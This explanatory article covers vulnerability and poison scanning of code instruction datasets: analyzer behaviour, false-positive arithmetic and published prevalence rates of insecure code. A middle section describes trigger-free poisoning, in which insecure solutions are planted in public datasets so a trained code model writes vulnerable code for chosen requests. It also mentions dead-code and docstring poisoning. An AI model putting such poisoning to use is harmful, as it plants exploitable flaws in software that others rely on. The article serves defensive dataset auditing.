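# Base rates and false positives when scanning code instruction data for vulnerabilities

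## What a scan looks for and what counts as a false positive

Code instruction data teaches a language model to answer programming requests. Each training example, called an instruction pair, consists of a task in natural language and a code solution. A developer starts from a base model, which has learned from large amounts of source code to continue an unfinished program. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller set of instruction pairs. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage as the one that connects a command like "write a function that sorts a list of strings by length" with the code that carries it out.

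A model trained this way can learn the flaws in its training solutions along with the skills. A developer may therefore scan the solutions for vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that let an attacker make a program do something its owner never intended, and remove the flawed solutions before training. The developer may also hope that the scan catches poison, which means samples that someone planted to make the trained model misbehave. An alarm can correctly identify a vulnerability and still be a false positive for poison, because the flaw may be an accident.

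People wrote the earliest solutions. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that dataset builders paired GitHub functions with their comments and collected questions and answers from StackExchange. It adds that the quality of this material varies by contributor and is hard to filter. Later builders used models to generate data. For Code Alpaca, a strong model expanded a small set of human-written tasks into a large synthetic set. Evol-Instruct has a model rewrite easy tasks into harder ones, while OSS-Instruct gives a model fragments of real open-source code and asks it to write tasks based on them.

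*OpenCodeInstruct* (Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues, 2025), built at the chip company NVIDIA, is the largest of the public sets. It holds 5 million Python samples, expanded from 25,443 programming-contest problems and 1.43 million tasks that a model derived from GitHub functions. A model from the Qwen family wrote the solutions, wrote ten unit tests for each, and graded each solution on whether it met the requirements, had correct logic and handled edge cases, but not on security. A vulnerable solution can pass this usual kind of quality control, because a typical unit test gives a function ordinary input.

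*Taught by the Flawed* (Xia and Alalfi, 2025) tested whether removing insecure code before training makes a model's code more secure. The researchers scanned 113,811 Python functions from GitHub with Bandit, a static analyzer (a program that looks for known weaknesses in code without running it), and removed the 6,965 it flagged. They trained one copy of a small model on the full set and another on the remainder, then gave both five tasks that invite security mistakes. On three tasks, neither copy wrote anything coherent enough to judge, and on a fourth both were secure. They differed only on a database lookup, where the copy trained on the full set pasted the username into the query text and the other used placeholders. One difference on one prompt is weak evidence, as the researchers acknowledge. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 papers,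 also found controlled experiments in which filtering or rewriting the training data changed the quality of the generated code, though only in particular settings.

### One task, two solutions

The database lookup is a convenient example. Suppose the task is "Write a function that fetches a user's record from a SQLite database by username." Here are two solutions.

```python
# Insecure
def get_user(conn, username):
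    cur = conn.cursor()
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '%s'" % username)
    return cur.fetchone()

# Secure
def get_user(conn, username):
    cur = conn.cursor()
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (username,))
    return cur.fetchone()
```

For the username `alice`, both functions return the same row. If a visitor types `' OR '1'='1` instead, the first function pastes it into the query, which becomes `SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'`. Every row meets that condition, so the visitor gets somebody's record without knowing a valid name. The second function passes the username separately from the query, so the database treats it as a value and finds no such user. Python's *sqlite3* documentation warns against the first form and recommends the second. The first function's flaw is SQL injection, number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE),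 the standard catalogue of software weakness types.

To find the insecure version, Bandit parses the code into a syntax tree, a structured outline of the program's statements and expressions, and runs checks over the tree. The check for this flaw, B608, reports any string that looks like a SQL statement and is built with `%`, `+`, `.format` or an f-string. The report has low confidence by default and medium confidence if the string is inside a call to `execute` or `executemany`. The first solution builds its SQL string inside one of these calls, so Bandit reports it with medium confidence. The second uses a fixed SQL string with a question mark as a placeholder, so B608 doesn't report it.

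Semgrep, another analyzer, uses patterns that look like code. The two main devices, explained in Semgrep's *pattern syntax* guide, are names such as `$CUR`, which stand for any expression, and three dots, which stand for whatever may come in that place. The pattern `$CUR.execute("..." % $X)` would match the insecure line whatever the cursor's name and the query's text. It would not match the same mistake written as an f-string, which needs its own pattern. The three dots cannot extend from an inner block of code to an outer one, so a pattern for "build the query, then execute it" can miss a query built inside an `if` block and executed after it.

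Neither kind of match depends on where the username comes from, so safe code gets into the results. For example, a function that accepts only `users` or `orders` as a table name and then builds `"SELECT * FROM " + table` gives an attacker nothing to exploit, but it still fits the pattern B608 describes. According to its documentation, a similar check, PyCharm Security's *SQL100*, does not verify whether the input is sanitized. Rules that look for string building can also miss faulty code. CodeQL's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* includes, among its bad examples, a query whose placeholder is correct except for the quotation marks around it. Such a rule would miss this query because the code does not build a string.

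CodeQL, the analyzer that last query belongs to, flags a database call only if it finds a path to it from data that a user controls, such as a field in a web request. In a complete application, this should prevent many false positives. But an instruction pair is often a single function like `get_user`, which takes the username as a parameter and contains no web request, so CodeQL may find no user-controlled data to trace. Whether some samples are flagged therefore depends on the choice of analyzer.

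### Vulnerable code and planted code

Suppose next that an attacker wrote the insecure `get_user`. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) examines this threat. A clean sample pairs a description with secure code, while a poisoned one pairs the same description with insecure code that does the same job. Many earlier attacks relied on a trigger, a rare word or odd fragment that later sets off the bad behaviour, and a defender could search for it. The attack Improta examines has no trigger. The attacker only has to get the samples into a public repository or an open dataset that developers download. A model that trains on enough of them writes normal code for most requests and vulnerable code for requests that resemble the chosen descriptions.

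A planted query can be identical to one that a hurried programmer posted to a forum, so an analyzer that reads only the code must classify both the same way. Any evidence of intent lies in provenance, the record of where a sample came from and who contributed it, which He and colleagues list among the field's open research needs.

The person scanning has to say what the scan is for before anyone can call a flag right or wrong. A flag on the forum programmer's query is correct if the target is vulnerable code, but a false positive if the target is planted code. NIST's *False Positive*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, gives two definitions from different NIST publications. One covers alerts that wrongly indicate a vulnerability, and the other covers security tools that wrongly classify benign content as malicious. Both apply to a dataset scan.

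Sorting samples by hand gives four cases.

| Case | Example | A flag, if the target is vulnerable code | A flag, if the target is planted code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent and secure | The query with a placeholder | False positive | False positive |
| Innocent and vulnerable | The string-built query, written in haste | Correct | False positive |
| Planted and vulnerable | The same query, swapped in by an attacker | Correct | Correct |
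| Planted, not recognisably vulnerable | Inert code that exists to influence training | False positive, if the code is safe to run | Correct |

Innocent vulnerable code, or benign insecure code, causes most of the problems discussed below because it is common. The fourth row covers two different things. Some planted material is not a vulnerability. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes attackers who insert dead code, which never runs or has no effect when it does, and others who hide insecure examples inside docstrings, the descriptive text at the head of a Python function. *Train in Vain* (2026) presents a scheme for dataset owners who want to deter others from training on their code without permission. The scheme adds fragments that compile and leave the program's behaviour unchanged, and a model fine-tuned on the result improves less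 than it otherwise would. A vulnerability scanner that doesn't flag such code is right about vulnerabilities but still misses planted material.

The fourth row also includes planted code that is vulnerable in a way none of the analyzer's rules describe, so the scanner fails on both targets. This happens often. In one of Improta's tests, Semgrep missed 25 of 60 planted vulnerabilities.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

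That test gives all the numbers needed to define the usual measures. Improta put 60 poisoned samples into a training set of 1,200 and ran Semgrep on the whole set with security rules for Python. A sample that matches a rule counts as flagged once, no matter how many of its lines match.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Not poison | 80 | 1,060 | 1,140 |
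| Total | 115 | 1,085 | 1,200 |

The base rate is the share of all samples that have the property the scan looks for, here 60 of 1,200, or 5%. When the property is poison, the base rate is the poisoning rate. Recall is the share of samples with the property that the detector flags, here 35 of 60, or 58%. Precision is the share of flagged samples that have the property, here 35 of 115, or 30%. The false positive rate is the share of samples without the property that the detector flags, here 80 of 1,140, or 7%. Improta also reports accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, but notes that accuracy is misleading when poison is rare.

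Readers can easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. In this test, Semgrep flagged 115 samples, and 80 of those flags were wrong. Those 80 samples are 7% of all innocent samples, which is the false positive rate, but 70% of the flagged samples.

Precision and recall also trade off against each other, and the user of an analyzer can often choose the balance. Someone who acts only on Bandit's medium-confidence reports of SQL injection discards many doubtful matches. They also miss code that stores a string-built query in a variable on one line and executes it on the next, because Bandit assigns only low confidence when the string is outside the `execute` call.

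The clean samples in Improta's data were manually reviewed to make sure they were secure, which limits how far its 30% applies to ordinary datasets. The set had almost no benign insecure code (the second row of the table of cases). Nearly every vulnerable sample was planted, so vulnerable code and planted code were almost the same target, and the 80 false positives were false for both. Real instruction data includes benign insecure code, so the two targets differ. If an analyzer flags ten pairs, of which two are secure, seven contain honest mistakes and one was planted, its precision is 80% for vulnerable code and 10% for planted code. Precision, recall and the false positive rate are therefore close to meaningless unless the target is stated.

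Sixty poisoned samples in 1,200 is also a high rate. For a case with rarer poison, consider a dataset of 100,000 instruction pairs, 250 of them poisoned, which we will call the worked dataset. Its size is ordinary, since the public sets that Ahmad and colleagues list beside their own run from 20,000 to 435,000 samples. The 250 is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic, not a measurement from a real collection. It gives a base rate for poison of 0.25%, or one pair in 400, which is a twentieth of the rate in Improta's test. The other 99,750 pairs are innocent, some secure and some vulnerable. We don't need to assume how many are vulnerable, because researchers have scanned and reviewed the kinds of code such pairs come from.

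## How common insecure code is in human-written sources

The number of vulnerable pairs among the worked dataset's 99,750 innocent pairs depends first on where the pairs came from. Published rates of vulnerable code in human-written sources run from under 1% to over 90%. Careless programming explains only part of that spread. Researchers also used different tools, counted different units (a snippet, an answer, or a whole question), and divided by very different totals, so a rate means little without its denominator. They did not try to separate accidental vulnerabilities from planted ones, so their counts would include any poison in the sources.

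Much of the work concerns Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers whose posts have ended up in both software and training data.

### Stack Overflow code that deals with security

In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) started with all 818,572 questions and 1,165,350 answers about Android programming on the site as of March 2016. They kept only snippets that call a security library, such as those for encryption, certificates or logins, which left 3,834 distinct snippets. Two reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements, read the 1,360 snippets that came from answers and labelled 420 insecure. The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels, using only the words and symbols in each snippet, and ran it over the whole collection. This gave a total of 1,161 insecure snippets, or 30% of the 3,834.

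The labelling was lenient. A snippet counted as insecure only if it did something obviously unsafe, such as accepting any certificate a server presents or encrypting with a key written into the code. Outdated practices that an attacker could not easily exploit counted as secure. The secure group also included 342 hand-read snippets that turned out to have nothing to do with security, for example because they used a hash function only to organise data. Of the other 1,018 hand-read snippets, 420 (41%) were labelled insecure.

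The classifier also undercounted a little. In the best of five test rounds it caught 65 of 84 insecure snippets and wrongly flagged 7 of 188 secure ones, so it reported 72 where there were really 84. Anyone who knows a detector's precision and recall can correct for this:

base rate = flag rate × precision ÷ recall

The formula works because flag rate times precision and base rate times recall both give the share of samples that the detector flags correctly. For the snippets from questions, which the reviewers did not read, the formula converts a flag rate of 30% to a base rate of about 35%. Most figures below are uncorrected flag rates, because the researchers rarely measured recall.

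Fischer and colleagues' average combines topics with very different rates of insecure code. In the hand-read set, 159 of 189 snippets on symmetric encryption (where the same key encrypts and decrypts) were insecure, as were 277 of 431 on TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. For message digests, the short fingerprints that hash functions compute, 14 of 392 snippets were insecure. None of the 279 snippets on digital signatures were insecure, and most of them only read an existing signature.

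Researchers who look only at the difficult topics therefore find higher rates. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019), which covers Java security, reports insecure advice in 355 of 505 posts (70%) about TLS and its predecessor SSL. In that study, at least 41% of all security-related answers posted each year were insecure. In *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2024) applied 13 rules to 3,426 posts that use Java's standard library for symmetric encryption and found violations in 3,174 (92%).

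Part of the gap between that 92% and the 84% that Fischer and colleagues found in encryption snippets comes from how the studies define a violation. Firouzi and Ghafari treat every use of CBC, a common way of chaining encrypted blocks, as a violation. Fischer and colleagues accepted CBC outside client-server programs, because the known attack needs a server to query. Firouzi and Ghafari also count whole posts rather than snippets. A post counts if either the question or the accepted answer breaks a rule, and people often post a question because their encryption code is not working.

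Dividing the same 1,161 insecure Android snippets by the about 1.3 million Android posts that contained some code gives a rate of 0.09% instead of 30%. That is certainly too low as a rate for all kinds of vulnerable code, since Fischer and colleagues did not look for SQL injection or anything else outside the security libraries. But it is roughly the chance that a randomly drawn Android post with code misuses one of those libraries.

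These flaws are also rarely fixed. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, traced 2,370 of the Android snippets through to September 2023 and found that only nine had gone from insecure to secure. They also describe a second collection of 16,343 snippets, which Fischer and other colleagues labelled in 2018. About 62% of these are labelled insecure, twice the earlier share. Edits to old posts cannot explain the doubling. New posts may have been worse, but a different selection of snippets or a different classifier could account for the whole increase, and neither the 2018 classifier nor its training data is available to check.

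### Python answers: three rates from one search

In *Snakes in Paradise?*, Rahman, Farhana and Imtiaz (2019) collected every answer to a set of questions that Python projects on GitHub link to, without limiting the questions to security topics. The 44,966 answers contained 529,054 blocks of code. The researchers searched these blocks for the names of functions that programmers often use insecurely, sorted into categories such as code injection, weak ciphers and unprotected connections. This method is cruder than Bandit or Semgrep because it matches a function's name regardless of how the surrounding code uses the function.

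The search matched 3,685 blocks (the count Firouzi and Ghafari cite), which is 0.7% of all blocks. At least one match appeared in 7.1% of answers, and 18.1% of questions had an answer containing a match, so the rate varies by a factor of 26 depending on the unit counted. For instruction data, the per-answer rate is usually the most useful, since a dataset builder typically turns one answer into one pair. Keeping only accepted answers, as a builder might do for quality, would not have lowered the rate, since 9.8% of them contained a match.

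Jallow and Bugiel repeated the search on data from June 2022. The share of questions with an insecure answer fell from 18.1% to 4.9%, and the share of accepted answers with a match fell from 9.8% to 2.2%. These drops do not necessarily mean that the site's Python code had become much safer.

The other counts make that hard to believe. The number of answers rose from 44,966 to 72,202, but the number of code blocks fell from 529,054 to 239,575, so the average answer went from about twelve blocks to about three. Matches for code injection rose from 2,319 to 5,734. Across the four categories for which Jallow and Bugiel give both counts, matching snippets rose from 3,660 to 6,506. If few snippets fall into two categories, the rate per block rose from 0.7% to 2.7% while the rate per question fell by almost three quarters.

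Ordinary editing would not remove more than half of the code from a growing archive. Jallow and Bugiel ran their script on the 2018 data and got the original numbers, so the search is probably not the cause, and the data is a more likely one. Both teams used SOTorrent, a version of the Stack Overflow archive that records the history of each snippet. Its maintainers had stopped issuing releases by 2022, so Jallow and Bugiel built the newer version themselves with the maintainers' software. Their build may handle old versions of a post differently, but that is a guess. Either way, the 4.9% figure is weak evidence that Python answers improved, and the older figure of 7.1% per answer is no safer as an estimate for today.

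### C and C++: separating the code from the tool

In *A Study of C/C++ Code Weaknesses on Stack Overflow* (2022), Zhang, Wang and colleagues scanned answers with Cppcheck, a static analyzer for C and C++. Jallow and Bugiel report that the data, from December 2018, held 724,784 snippets of at least five lines, that Guesslang, a language-detection program, classified 646,716 of them as C or C++, and that Cppcheck found weaknesses in 11,748. That is 1.8% of the snippets classified as C or C++ and 1.6% of all those with at least five lines.

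Jallow and Bugiel ran a newer version of Cppcheck on the June 2022 data, and it flagged 30,254 of 938,643 snippets, or 3.2%. They conclude that the site now holds proportionally more vulnerable C and C++ code, but an appendix to their paper suggests the opposite.

The original team had not released its code or said which version of Cppcheck it used, so Jallow and Bugiel tried 15 versions on the original list of vulnerable answers and chose 1.86 as the closest match. They also had to drop Guesslang, because the old version was no longer available and the new one misclassified many C and C++ answers as Java. They then ran the old and new analyzers on both datasets.

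| | 2018 data (724,784 snippets) | 2022 data (938,643 snippets) |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, with Guesslang | 11,748 (1.6%) | |
| Cppcheck 1.86, without Guesslang | 16,533 (2.3%) | 20,450 (2.2%) |
| Cppcheck 2.13, without Guesslang | 24,699 (3.4%) | 30,254 (3.2%) |

The flagged share falls slightly from 2018 to 2022 with either version of the analyzer. The newer version flags about 50% more snippets than the older one in both datasets.

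The last published figure is 18,506 snippets higher than the first. Taking the table in order, changes to the method on the old data (no Guesslang, and possibly a different version of Cppcheck) account for 4,785 of these, the newer analyzer for 8,166, and the newer data for 5,555. If the newer snippets had been as bad as the old ones, the archive's growth would have added about 7,300. The changes in method, including the newer analyzer, therefore explain the doubling of the rate, and the code seems to have become very slightly better, if it changed at all.

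Jallow and Bugiel say they reported results from the newer analyzer because researchers repeating the study in later years would have used it. That is a fair choice, since they were asking whether a later study would reach different conclusions, but the results don't show whether the code got worse.

In all of these percentages, a snippet counts as clean if Cppcheck could not parse it, and forum snippets are often fragments or not C at all. The old version parsed 170,974 of the 2018 snippets, and the new version parsed 388,749 of the 2022 ones. Among the snippets it could parse, Cppcheck flagged 9.7% of those from 2018 and 7.8% of those from 2022. Anyone who discards code that does not parse when building an instruction dataset should expect rates closer to these.

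In the 2022 data, 93% of the flagged snippets had a weakness in their first version, and 81% had never been revised, so downloading a newer copy of the site does little to make a dataset more secure. Jallow and Bugiel also reran DICOS, a detector that looks for signs of security fixes in a snippet's edit history. Its precision fell sharply on the newer data, so its counts can't be used to estimate prevalence.

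### What happens when people read the code

In *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*, Verdi, Sami and colleagues (2019) reviewed code snippets by hand instead of using an analyzer. They collected 72,483 snippets from all versions of 1,325 C++ answers that files on GitHub link to. A program sorted the snippets into 2,056 groups of exact duplicates, and the reviewers read one from each group. In a first pass, they marked 498 snippets as possibly vulnerable. In a second pass, they also read the original question and any comments, and judged 99 snippets in 69 answers to be vulnerable. The work took 868 hours.

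The abstract reports 99 vulnerable snippets against a total of 72,483, which would be 0.14%. The rate is 4.8% of the 2,056 groups that people reviewed, or 5.2% of answers (69 of 1,325). Either of these is better than the first figure, which divides a count made after removing duplicates by a total that includes them. Duplicates also matter for training data because many builders remove them, which changes the base rate if vulnerable code is copied more or less often than secure code.

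Even with human review, the count depends on definitions. The three reviewers' initial agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.26, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A group of graduate students and their professor then discussed the cases and settled them by majority vote. The most common label was "bad coding practices", which Verdi and colleagues describe as weaknesses that are not exploitable in themselves. A stricter reviewer would have counted fewer than 99, though a different group might have counted more.

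### Functions from repositories, paired with descriptions

Repository code is closer in form to an instruction pair when each function has a docstring. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, extracted about 73 million such Python functions from 24 million files in The Stack, a public collection of source code. They removed tests, empty placeholders, long functions, and functions with very short descriptions, among others. Of the 5.5 million pairs left, they put 4,413,130 into a training set and scanned them with Semgrep.

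Semgrep flagged 219,723 functions, or 4.98% of the set. Although 582 of the 686 rules concerned security, only about a fifth of the findings did (some 44,000 functions, or 1% of the set). About 53% of the findings were breaches of recommended practice, such as opening a file without specifying its text encoding or sending a web request without a time limit.

The 1% is approximate because it is unclear what the security category's one-fifth share is a share of. Improta and colleagues describe it as a share of flagged functions, but the shares of all the categories add up to about 100%, which fits a count of individual issues better, since one function can have several. If a fifth of the 310,051 issues concerned security, they affected at most 1.4% of functions.

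The most common security finding, at 24% of the total, was unsafe deserialization (CWE-502), in which a program rebuilds objects from data that an attacker may have altered. SQL injection came second, so it affected at most about 0.3% of functions, which is close to the 0.25% of the worked dataset that is poisoned. A search for planted SQL injection alone would turn up far fewer accidental flaws than a search for vulnerable code in general.

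Xia and Alalfi found a higher rate in a similar source. Bandit flagged 6.1% of their functions, which came from CodeSearchNet, a collection of documented code from open-source projects. The researchers had expected 10% to 15%. Their code probably wasn't six times as insecure as the functions in The Stack, because the 6.1% reflects a broader definition of security. For example, their list of vulnerabilities includes a web request without a time limit, which Semgrep files under recommended practice. The 6.1% is therefore closer to Semgrep's 4.98% for issues of every kind than to its 1%.

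There is little evidence that these flags are correct. Xia and Alalfi expected some false positives but considered their dataset too large to check by hand. Improta and colleagues checked 400 randomly chosen issues and judged 97.75% of them genuine. But if a fifth of all issues concern security, only about 80 of the 400 would have been security issues.

An earlier result appears to conflict with both because it measured something different. Siddiq and colleagues, whose work Improta and colleagues set out to corroborate, found problems in 39% to 97% of the Python functions in three datasets. They used PyLint, which checks style as well as errors, and the most common findings were bad indentation and overly long lines, so these rates are almost no evidence about security. Improta and colleagues removed exactly those problems by running an automatic formatter over every function before scanning.

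Style checkers commonly give this kind of result. *Python Coding Style Compliance on Stack Overflow* (2019) reports style violations in 93.87% of 407,097 snippets. A study of JavaScript answers reported at least one rule violation in each of 336,643 snippets. When Jallow and Bugiel reran that analysis on the same data, 45.5% of the snippets had no rule violations, only errors that stopped the tool from parsing them.

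Scanning larger units also raises the rate, even with security rules. *Share, But Be Aware* (2019) reports that 1,817 of 5,822 public Python Gists (31%) contain at least one of 13 "security smells", patterns that hint at a weakness. Gists are short files or notes that programmers share through GitHub. A Gist can hold a whole script, which has more places for a flaw than a single function does. The smells also include hard-coded secrets such as passwords, which people may be more likely to leave in a quick private script than in a documented library function.

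Researchers can also estimate prevalence without an analyzer, by counting the files in which programmers later fixed a bug. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, matched the files in the second version of The Stack against the history of nearly all public repositories. They found newer versions of 17% of the files, and 17% of those newer versions were bug fixes, judging by their commit messages, so about 2.9% of all files contain a bug that somebody later fixed. Only a small part of the fixes concerned known vulnerabilities, but the dataset's smaller, cleaned edition still contained files open to 6,947 vulnerabilities in the public CVE catalogue, which lists flaws in specific products.

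Unlike a static analyzer, this method rarely flags code that nobody considered faulty, but it misses every unfixed flaw. Programmers never modified 58% of the files after creating them, so the history contains no evidence about whether those files are flawed.

### Which rate to use

The table gathers the main rates. "Flagged" means that a tool or a search reported the sample, with no general check by people.

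| Source | Unit counted | Tool and definition | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android posts, Fischer and colleagues | Distinct snippet that calls a security library | Human labels and a classifier; plainly insecure use | 30% |
| Java posts on symmetric encryption, Firouzi and Ghafari | Post | 13 rules, partly checked by hand | 92% |
| Python answers, Rahman and colleagues | Code block / answer / question | Search for names of risky functions | 0.7% / 7.1% / 18.1% |
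| The same search on 2022 data, Jallow and Bugiel | Question | Same | 4.9% |
| C and C++ answers, 2018 and 2022 data, Jallow and Bugiel | Snippet of five lines or more | Flagged by Cppcheck 2.13 | 3.4% and 3.2% |
| C and C++ answers, 2022 data, Jallow and Bugiel | Snippet that the analyzer could parse | Flagged by Cppcheck 2.13 | 7.8% |
| C++ answers linked from GitHub, Verdi and colleagues | Snippet after removing duplicates | Human review | 4.8% |
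| Python Gists, *Share, But Be Aware* | Whole Gist | Static analysis for 13 security smells | 31% |
| Functions from The Stack, Improta and colleagues | Documented Python function | Flagged by Semgrep, any issue / security only | 5.0% / about 1% |
| Functions from CodeSearchNet, Xia and Alalfi | Documented Python function | Flagged by Bandit | 6.1% |
| Three Python datasets, Siddiq and colleagues | Function | Flagged by PyLint, mostly for style | 39% to 97% |

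For pairs of GitHub functions and their docstrings, Semgrep's security rules can reasonably be expected to flag about 1%, and Bandit about 6%. Averaging the two rates would be a mistake because they measure different things. It is better to use the rate for the analyzer that will do the scanning, with the same version and rules where possible, since the Cppcheck comparison shows that an upgrade alone can raise the count by half.

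The rate per answer is the natural starting point for pairs taken from programming forums. The Python figure of 7% is best treated as a rough guide, because it comes from a crude search of 2018 data and its replication gave odd results. For C and C++, 3% is a suitable estimate if the collection keeps every snippet of reasonable length, or 8% if it keeps only code that parses.

A dataset about encryption or secure connections calls for a much higher estimate, from 30% insecure for a mix of security tasks to 60% or more for the error-prone ones. Such tasks can also account for most of the vulnerable pairs in a general dataset. If they make up 5% of the pairs and 60% of those are insecure, while the rate among the other pairs is 1%, the overall rate is about 4%, and three quarters of the vulnerable pairs come from that 5%. A builder who knows the mix of tasks can predict the number of flags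 much better than one who applies a single average.

All of these rates are for human-written solutions. If the dataset in the worked example consisted of documented functions from GitHub, Semgrep's security rules would flag about 1,000 of its unpoisoned pairs, and Bandit would flag about 6,100. The dataset has only 250 poisoned pairs, so even Semgrep would flag about four unpoisoned pairs for every poisoned one, assuming it caught all 250.

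## How common insecure code is in model-written solutions

In many newer instruction sets, a language model wrote the solutions, so the share of vulnerable pairs depends on how often that model, called the teacher, writes insecure code. Researchers have measured this many times, but nearly always on tasks they chose because a model could easily get them wrong. Results around 40% are common. Applying that rate to the worked dataset would give about 40,000 vulnerable pairs, but the true number is probably closer to a tenth of that or less.

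### How a teacher's mistakes reach the dataset

A dataset builder usually gives the teacher model existing problems or code fragments as seeds to turn into tasks and solutions, then tests the results. *SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) describes one such dataset, KodCode-V1, as fully synthetic. It holds 487,000 problems with solutions and test suites, and records what fraction of GPT-4o's attempts on each problem, up to ten, passed the tests.

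Instructions can also be written after the code. In *Secure-Instruct*, Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025) had two models write programs based on entries from the CWE catalogue, then asked for an instruction to fit each program. They accepted a program as secure only if neither CodeQL nor SonarQube, another static analyzer, found a vulnerability in it.

Builders of general-purpose instruction datasets usually test only whether the code works, which lets many flaws through. Wang and colleagues ran four open-weight models on CWEval, a benchmark that tests whether each program works and whether an attack on it succeeds. The prompts did not mention security. Depending on the model, 37% to 46% of the working programs were insecure.

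Flaws can also come from the seeds, such as the code fragments used for OSS-Instruct. In *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) gave three models 300 Stack Overflow questions that contained vulnerable code. The models pointed out the vulnerability in 12.6% to 40% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. In one example, a programmer asks why a script adds stray characters to web addresses. The script also turns off certificate checks with `verify=False`. All three models explained the stray characters, but none mentioned the disabled checks. A teacher model that overlooks a flaw like this may leave it in the new solution, but these figures measure how often models warn about flaws, not how often flawed seeds produce flawed pairs.

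### What the benchmarks measure

The best-known figure is from 2022, when Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, and found about 40% of its programs vulnerable. Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, reuse 54 unfinished C and Python programs from that study, which cover 18 types of weakness. Codex, the model behind Copilot, produced 1,084 valid completions, of which 477 (44%) are labelled vulnerable.

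Each of the 54 programs is in the test because a particular weakness can occur in it. An early study of ChatGPT, *How Secure is Code Generated by ChatGPT?* (2023), used the same design. It requested 21 programs, each chosen to highlight the risk of one vulnerability, such as SQL injection in a program that uses a database. According to Li and colleagues, 16 of the programs (76%) were insecure, and ChatGPT corrected only 7 of those after further prompting. The 76% rate is for tasks chosen for their security risks.

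In Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), 11 more recent models tested in summer 2026 wrote insecure code on about 44% of tasks. The best, GPT-5.5, failed on 32%, and six others failed on 47% to 50%. Veracode sells security testing, so it has a commercial interest in a high number, and it judged the code with its own analyzer. The models also worked without the tools and review steps that a coding agent might have.

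The average has barely changed since the first report in the series, in which models failed on 45% of tasks. Older models wrote much of the public data, but if the same pattern holds outside Veracode's tests, the teacher model's age matters less than one might expect.

The choice of tasks matters far more. Veracode used 80 tasks, divided equally among four weaknesses and four programming languages. Averaged over the models tested, 87% of solutions were secure when the task involved choosing a cryptographic algorithm, and 83% when it involved SQL queries. Only 15% were secure against cross-site scripting, where a web page runs a visitor's input as code, and 12% against log injection, where unfiltered input lets an attacker forge log entries. For the same models, the insecure share would have been about 15% on a benchmark with only the cryptography and SQL tasks, and about 86% on one with only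 the other two kinds.

Veracode attributes the gap to the context available to the model. A placeholder in a SQL query is the safer choice wherever the value comes from, so a model can learn to always use one. Whether a string needs cleaning before it is logged depends on whether a user controls it, and a single function may not show that. The missing context is also a reason to be careful with the low scores, since a reviewer may not be able to tell whether a function is vulnerable if nothing in the instruction pair shows where the string came from.

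Benchmark designers also remove easy cases. Mou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write new unfinished programs for their test and found that 40% of the drafts already contained security features such as input validation. They kept only programs without such features, because the others would have been a poor test of the model completing them. That makes sense for a benchmark, but an instruction set would normally keep cases where the teacher model added security features without being asked.

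### From test tasks to a whole dataset

Most instruction pairs ask for something like sorting a list, parsing a date or adding up a column of numbers, where there is little chance to write an exploitable flaw. The rate for a whole dataset therefore depends on how many tasks are relevant to security at all:

vulnerable share = (relevant share × insecure rate on relevant tasks) + (other share × insecure rate on other tasks)

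Suppose 10% of the tasks are relevant to security, 40% of the solutions to those tasks are insecure, and the solutions to the other tasks are all safe. Then 10% × 40% = 4% of the solutions are vulnerable. In the worked dataset, 3,990 of the 99,750 unpoisoned pairs would be vulnerable, or about 16 for every poisoned pair. If 1% of the solutions to the other tasks were also insecure, the total would rise to 4.9%.

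The 10% is an assumption, but it can be compared with one measurement. To find training material on secure coding, Wang and colleagues took a tenth of KodCode-V1 and had a language model list the weaknesses that a plausible solution to each task might contain. They kept every task with at least one listed weakness, which came to 1,327 of roughly 48,700 tasks, or 2.7%.

Even this small share depends on a broad definition of insecure code. The most common weakness on the lists, with 210 mentions, was uncontrolled recursion, where a function calls itself too many times. Path traversal, where an attacker uses a file name to reach files outside the intended folder, had 201. A recursive function in a programming exercise poses much less risk than a login form that leaks its database. On the other hand, the classifier may have missed relevant tasks, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often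 it did. Their main text and appendix also name different models as the classifier, so the measurement would be hard to repeat exactly.

Using 2.7% instead of 10% lowers the estimate from 4% to 1.1%, or about 1,100 pairs in the worked dataset. The actual rate could well be lower, because the 40% comes from tasks designed to expose models' mistakes, and tasks where a weakness is merely possible should produce fewer insecure solutions. The table shows how the estimate changes with both inputs. The 15% column uses the rate for Veracode's SQL and cryptography tasks, and the 25% row is a guess at a set with many web and database tasks.

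| Share of tasks relevant to security | If 15% of their solutions are insecure | If 40% are insecure |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7% (measured in KodCode-V1) | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| 10% (assumed) | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| 25% (assumed, many web and database tasks) | 3.8% | 10.0% |

The estimates differ by a factor of 25, and much of the difference comes from the mix of tasks. A dataset builder can measure that mix with fairly little effort by reading a few hundred randomly chosen tasks, without judging any code.

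### Scans of model-written code

Scanning the solutions directly would avoid these assumptions, but no one appears to have published a security scan of the solutions in Code Alpaca, Evol-Instruct or OSS-Instruct, even though all three are well known and a scan with Bandit or Semgrep would take little effort. The closest substitute is a scan of chatbot conversations.

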